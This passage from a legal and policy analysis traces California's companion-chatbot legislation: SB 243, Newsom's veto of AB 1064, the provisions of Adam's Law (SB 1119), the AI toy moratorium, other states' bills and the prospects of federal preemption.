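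The foundation first objected to the ban on unpredictable rewards and encouragement of more use. It doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting what all users, including adults, could experience. The September amendments removed the ban, so this objection doesn't apply to the law, although the Senate's final floor analysis still quotes it. Child-safety groups regretted losing the ban, but it was one of the hardest provisions to defend in court.

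The objection to the crisis protocol still applies. The foundation accepted that the state has a compelling interest in preventing suicide, but argued that operators could not tell what counts as an adequate protocol because of the words "including, but not limited to", which are still in the statute. The September rewording may have made the problem worse. Earlier versions required a protocol for responding to what users said, while the enacted one requires a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing certain content, which is closer to a direct restriction on speech. The law does let operators write their own protocols and specifies only the referral, but if someone sued, a judge would have to decide whether the protocol was good enough.

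The foundation also objected to the warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, arguing that it assumes all such chatbots pose risks. The requirement became law too. The warning is milder than that, since "may" and "some" allow for a harmless chatbot. But whether a product suits children is a matter of judgment, and courts give states more latitude to make companies disclose plain facts than judgments.

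That distinction was central to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, a state may require disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and reasonably related to a substantial government interest. The staff thought a notice that a chatbot isn't human would probably meet this standard, though a court might ask whether it appeared too often. The final law requires fewer of these notices, which should weaken that objection.

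The staff were more worried about the annual reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories of controversial speech. The staff saw a similar risk in SB 243, which would have made operators identify and count users' statements about suicide, though they noted that the bill's reports were narrower and served a compelling interest. Padilla told the committee he was willing to keep working on the First Amendment issues.

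The final version no longer requires operators to report those statements, which makes the reports less informative but reduces this legal risk. It may have created another risk, because operators must now describe their protocols for keeping the chatbot from discussing suicide, and this resembles the disclosure of moderation policies that the court blocked in *X Corp.* If a court struck down the reporting requirement or the suitability warning, the rest of SB 243 could survive because the act makes its provisions severable.

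### AB 1064 and the governor's choice

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 also shrank in the legislature. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), the original bill would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots, social scoring systems and some facial recognition for children. It would also have required AI developers to classify their systems by their potential harm to children, and to get a parent's written consent before training a model on a child's personal information. The final bill covered only companion chatbots.

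It would have prohibited operators from offering one to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behavior. As the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) sets out, the list covered:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
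- encouraging the child to harm others or take part in illegal activity
- erotic or sexually explicit exchanges
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or desires ahead of facts or safety
- pursuing engagement at the expense of these safeguards

AB 1064's supporters, including Attorney General Rob Bonta, wanted companion chatbots to be safe before children could use them. Common Sense's coalition argued that the harm comes from design choices, such as simulating intimacy to keep children talking. If so, SB 243's reminder every three hours does not address the cause. Because operators may not know their users' ages, AB 1064 would also have required them, from 2027, to treat a user as a child unless they had reasonably determined otherwise.

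The opponents' best argument was against the words "not foreseeably capable", because a large language model can produce almost any text and no operator can rule out every bad reply. CCIA's coalition gave the example of weight-loss tips, which are harmless to most teenagers but might encourage one with an undisclosed eating disorder. It also asked how a chatbot should put facts ahead of a child's beliefs when a seven-year-old asks about Santa. An operator that could not meet the standard would have to exclude minors, which would require some form of age assurance.

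In CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025), the coalition also argued that a ban on chatbots would unconstitutionally cut teenagers off from speech they have a right to receive. It cited the Supreme Court's 2011 decision to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The letter's economic argument was much weaker. The coalition warned that the state could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue, but those figures were for a scenario in which most practical AI tools were "effectively banned in California" or had hardly any users left, whereas AB 1064 would have restricted chatbots only for minors.

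How close the bill came to a general ban for minors depends on how it defined a companion chatbot. A system had to simulate a sustained humanlike relationship by remembering the user, carrying on a dialogue about personal matters, and asking unprompted emotional questions. An operator might have escaped the bill by switching off those questions for minors. CCIA argued that the bill didn't define "emotion-based" and that even a chatbot that asked whether the user needed anything might qualify. Bauer-Kahan maintained that educational tools would have remained available. A clearer definition might have settled much of this dispute.

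Newsday reported that Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13 and vetoed AB 1064 hours later. He issued no formal signing message for SB 243, which is not listed in Micheli's *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages* (2025). In a press statement, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (Governor of California, 2025), he said that chatbots and social media can "inspire, educate, and connect" but can also endanger children without "real guardrails". This reasoning could have justified signing AB 1064 as well.

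In his veto message for AB 1064, printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025), Newsom called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" and pointed to SB 243 as his response to them. He objected that AB 1064 was so broad that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He reasoned that teenagers will live with AI, so they need to learn how it works and how to judge what it produces, which they can't do if the law keeps it from them. He promised to work with legislators the following year on a bill that would build on SB 243.

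The governor's worry about a ban was reasonable given the "foreseeably capable" standard. But he overstated SB 243 when he wrote that it requires operators to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for younger users. It requires only reasonable measures to stop chatbots from producing sexually explicit visual material for users the operator knows are minors, or from directly encouraging them to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The two bills therefore differed more than he implied.

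Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed" that Newsom had sided with Big Tech (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). His main objection to AB 1064 was also the industry's, but some of his other decisions went against the industry. The trade group NetChoice had asked him to veto five bills, including AB 1064 but not SB 243 (Lilly, 2025, *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*). The governor's office announced that he had signed two of the others on the day he vetoed AB 1064: AB 56, which required warning labels on social media, and AB 1043, which required age signals from operating systems and app stores.

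## What followed in California, other states and Washington

California's next chatbot law, Adam's Law (SB 1119), builds partly on AB 1043, the age-signal law that Newsom signed in October 2025. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who wrote AB 1043, wrote Adam's Law with Padilla and Bauer-Kahan, starting from a plan that OpenAI had helped to draft.

### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media, the sponsor of AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a California ballot measure on chatbot rules. It covered age assurance, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy, audits and enforcement. In March, a coalition of child-safety and civil society groups criticized both the measure and the idea of OpenAI writing its own regulations. The advocacy group Children Now complained of "numerous loopholes" and weak enforcement. Common Sense and OpenAI then halted the effort, according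 to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for a July 1 hearing.

Padilla's bill and a parallel one by Wicks and Bauer-Kahan, AB 2023, built on the measure's framework. OpenAI supported the resulting law, even though the law is named after a teenager whose parents are suing the company. OpenAI said the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

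Common Sense and Mothers Against Media Addiction, which had both abandoned SB 243, supported SB 1119, as did Children Now and the Los Angeles school district. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego held out for language from a New York bill modeled on AB 1064. A teachers' union wanted to ban companies from programming chatbots to simulate friendship with children.

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed the bill unless it was amended. The coalition argued that operators could hardly predict "severe" psychological harm to "a reasonable child", because children differ so much. The American Innovators Network said that audits and risk assessments would cost startups disproportionately. TechNet objected that the bill brought back the audits that lawmakers had removed from SB 243, and that its time limits would apply to a 17-year-old using a general-purpose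 assistant for schoolwork. The schoolwork objection is fair, because the bill used SB 243's broad definition of a companion chatbot, so a student revising for an exam can reach a time limit without any emotional attachment to the software.

The bill still passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Adam Raine's parents called the bill "a serious and much needed step forward".

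### How Adam's Law works

The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets operators either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children, defined as anyone under 18. An operator that does the latter may not relax the default limits for an adult until it has actual knowledge that the user isn't a child. SB 243 gave operators a reason not to ask about age, but under Adam's Law an operator that doesn't ask must apply the children's protections to every user by default.

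Apps mainly establish a user's age through AB 1043's signal, which places the user in one of four age brackets. EPIC's *California tech legislation roundup* notes that AB 1043 doesn't require users to upload identity documents. Eichen and Leong explain that when the signal can't establish age, operators must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed rules under that law would accept facial age estimation or government identification, but not a user's own statement of their age. Some adults will probably have to show their face or an ID to keep using a chatbot without children's limits.

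An operator that bars children must check users' ages and publish how it does so, but is exempt from most of the other duties. An operator that allows children must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment covers physical, financial and severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.

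By default, the chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation into the next or send push notifications. A child may use it for up to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. For 16- and 17-year-olds, memory can be on by default if the operator has effective controls to stop it from weakening the safety measures.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, or flattering the child excessively. The same requirement applies to encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, discouraging breaks, and telling the child to hide their use of it. Much of this resembles AB 1064, but without that bill's "foreseeably capable" test. An operator can offer an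 imperfect chatbot as long as its precautions are reasonable, which largely meets Newsom's objection to AB 1064.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue over the crisis protocol, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and barred outputs, but only if the child suffered actual harm. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress.

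Suppose the 15-year-old in Fresno opens her companion app at noon one day in August 2027. The age signal places her in the 13-to-15 bracket, so by default the app must end her session by one o'clock. The law doesn't say how long she must wait before starting another. If she returns immediately, she reaches her daily limit at two, five hours short of the seven she planned. She could spend those five hours on other companies' chatbots, because the daily limit applies only to chatbots controlled by the same operator. A parent could also lift the limits, which would make the seven-hour chat legal, but the operator would still have to notify her periodically that she was talking to AI.

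If the operator negligently let her stay until seven without a parent's permission, a prosecutor could seek up to $5,000, or $10,000 if the court treated the session limit and the daily limit as separate violations. She would receive none of that money. Her family could recover her actual damages, but Adam's Law has no $1,000 minimum like SB 243's, so a small injury may not be worth a lawsuit. The operator could no longer defend itself by saying it had never asked her age, because it would have had to apply the same limits anyway.

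### What changed after July 1

The authors changed the bill considerably between the July hearing and the final votes. The table compares the version the committee heard with the enacted law.

| Subject | Version heard July 1 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Every year | Before release of a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Audits | Every year, starting 180 days after the attorney general adopted rules | Every two years, with the first generally due by January 1, 2029; firms under $500 million in revenue exempt until 2032 |
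| Audit reports | Full reports to the attorney general; possible access for researchers | Summaries to the attorney general and online; full reports to the attorney general on request, for cause |
| Warning to parents | Within 12 hours if a linked account showed a substantial risk of a covered harm | One of two options if the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm |
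| Push notifications | Off during specified hours | Off by default at all times |
| Manipulative replies | Ban on "excessively sycophantic" responses | Limits on flattery, romantic interest and emotional reliance |
| Punitive damages | Available to prosecutors and families | Not among the listed remedies |

Child-safety groups got clearer limits on simulated intimacy, and industry got fewer audits. The audit exemption for companies with revenue under $500 million is the more questionable concession. OpenAI and Google are far above that threshold, but many makers of specialized companion apps are probably below it, and their products are the most plainly designed for attachment. For five years after the law takes effect, parents may have to rely on those companies' own accounts of their safeguards. Operators that aren't exempt may also have to commission an extra audit before a major update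 if their assessments show a greater risk to children.

When an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the statute requires it to do at least one of two things: notify the parent, if the child's account is linked to one, or give the child a quick, direct way to reach a crisis line. It may not notify the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. Lecher wrote that an operator would have to alert parents if its chatbot detected such a threat, and Padilla's office described the rule in similar terms, but the statute is more flexible.

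That flexibility protects a teenager who fears a violent parent. It also lets an operator offer the crisis line without telling a caring parent, even when the accounts are linked. A separate provision requires operators to notify a parent, if practicable, once they know a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. They must also preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years, which would help a family that later sued.

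### A gap in the first half of 2027

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three duties to known minors when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. But its sections with the new defaults, barred outputs, crisis measures and advertising limits don't start until July 1. For the six months in between, operators will apparently have no duty under either law to take measures against sexually explicit material for known minors or to remind them to take breaks.

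The requirement to determine age is not delayed, so from January an operator will have to find out which users are children or give everyone protections that don't exist yet. SB 243's crisis protocol, suitability warning and notice for users who might mistake the chatbot for a human will still apply, and families will keep their rights under product liability law.

The gap looks like an accident. TechNet had complained in July that SB 243 and SB 1119 would impose overlapping duties, and the committee's staff suggested aligning them. Deleting the old duties removed the overlap, but the deletion should not have taken effect until July 1. Eichen and Leong give the same two dates, and a search found no legal commentary that reconciles them. Neither of Padilla's other 2026 chatbot bills restores the old duties. The legislature could pass an urgent correction in January, and operators that already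 have reminders and filters may leave them on.

### Toys and a shelved bill

On the same day as Adam's Law, Newsom signed SB 867, which bans making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot until January 1, 2031. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. An earlier version covered toys for anyone under 18. SB 243's private right of action applies to violations of SB 867.

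Padilla said that the bill "hits the pause button" while lawmakers work out safety rules, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*. Companies were already marketing AI toys for children as young as three. In 2025 the U.S. Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, examined four of them. Three used some version of ChatGPT, although OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) notes. Padilla cited cases in which toys had discussed explicit sexual practices and told children where to find knives and matches.

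Because a three-year-old can't judge a toy's advice, a handful of product tests is a reasonable basis for a temporary ban, even though such tests can't show how often children come to harm. The Senate approved the bill unanimously and the Assembly by 74 to 1, over the opposition of the Civil Justice Association of California and the state's retailers. Manufacturers may look for a way around the definition. The moratorium might not cover a talking bear that forgets each conversation, since the bear might not be able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

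SB 300, the follow-up bill that would have tightened SB 243's limits on sexual content, did not become law. The confusion over its knowledge standard may have come from the official digest, which used "constructive knowledge" where the bill's text used "actual knowledge". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection both interpreted the standard as actual knowledge. TechNet (2026) had opposed the bill since January, arguing that SB 243 should take effect first. On August 30, SB 300 was moved at an Assembly leader's request to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote. The next day the legislature passed Adam's Law, which repealed the provisions SB 300 would have amended.

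### Other states and Google's role

Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, and California's approach was one of several. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) groups California with New York as states that require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. New York's 2025 law goes further because its three-hour reminders also cover adults. From January 2027, California will have no fixed interval for reminders to users of any age.

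Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong, whereas SB 243 covers only chatbots that can meet social needs and does not require operators to find out which users are minors. Adam's Law brings California closer to Colorado. Draft regulations Colorado released in August suggest that largely the same age checks would satisfy both states.

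Technology companies have also been writing the bills. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes Google's part and reports that companies were trying to word safety rules to exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examines how a group of similar state bills define when a user counts as a child. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", while Arizona's applied its disclosure rules only to an "account holder" who was a minor. A teenager using a free chatbot without an account could fall outside the Arizona rule, even if she was obviously a minor. Some safety advocates call this a loophole. The Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objected to such provisions, but on different grounds.

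Adam's Law avoids that loophole because its protections apply unless the operator has established that the user is an adult. OpenAI's support for the law suggests that large companies can accept a strict age rule. They may even prefer it to dozens of different rules, particularly if they can already afford age checks.

### Federal preemption

Congress could still override all of these state laws. In June 2025, as Congress considered a budget bill with a moratorium on state AI regulation, Padilla said he couldn't think of anything "more irresponsible or stupid", according to Axios' *California AI bill advances as moratorium looms* (2025). The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill the following month.

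President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to draft legislation that would preempt such laws but leave lawful state protections for child safety in place. The order did not expressly apply that exception to the task force. The order itself could not repeal state laws, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months later.

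Several proposals in Congress would go further than the order could. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* says the draft would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". SB 243 governs how operators run chatbots, so the draft probably would not preempt it. Adam's Law is at greater risk of preemption because a company could argue that assessing a chatbot's design before release is part of developing it.

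Days later, the White House offered to support federal child-safety legislation, including the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification, if Congress preempted state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Free speech groups objected. The trade might not suit Padilla either, since lawmakers first drafted that act in 2022 for social media, before companion chatbots were widespread. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

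News coverage and bill records through mid-September 2026 showed no sign that Congress had enacted any of these proposals or that anyone had challenged SB 243 or Adam's Law in court. A challenge to Adam's Law would probably rest on the First Amendment, because the law restricts much more of what a chatbot can tell a child than SB 243 does. The Assembly committee's staff argued that the Constitution may not protect text that a model generates without a human choosing the message. They cited the Setzer case, in which a federal judge rejected Character.AI's free speech defense before the parties settled.

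One trial judge's ruling doesn't settle the question for California. The staff also quoted scholars who think a chatbot's output may carry protected speech when people carefully shape it to reflect their own views. Teenagers' right to receive information also complicates the question, though few judges are likely to think that right covers a chatbot telling a teenager it loves them.

Padilla has responded to the federal proposals by continuing to legislate. When Adam's Law passed, he accused Washington of "catering to their tech oligarchs" and said California was "filling the regulatory void". In an interview for Tech Policy Press's *States step in where Congress stalls on AI safeguards for kids*, he urged the federal government to take the issue more seriously and said California had "maybe even an obligation" to set standards that could influence the rest of the country.

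If Congress preempts state AI laws but makes an exception for child safety, the exception may protect Adam's Law better than SB 243, Padilla's other chatbot statute. Adam's Law would fit it easily, but once SB 243's duties to known minors lapse in January, most of its remaining provisions will protect users of every age.
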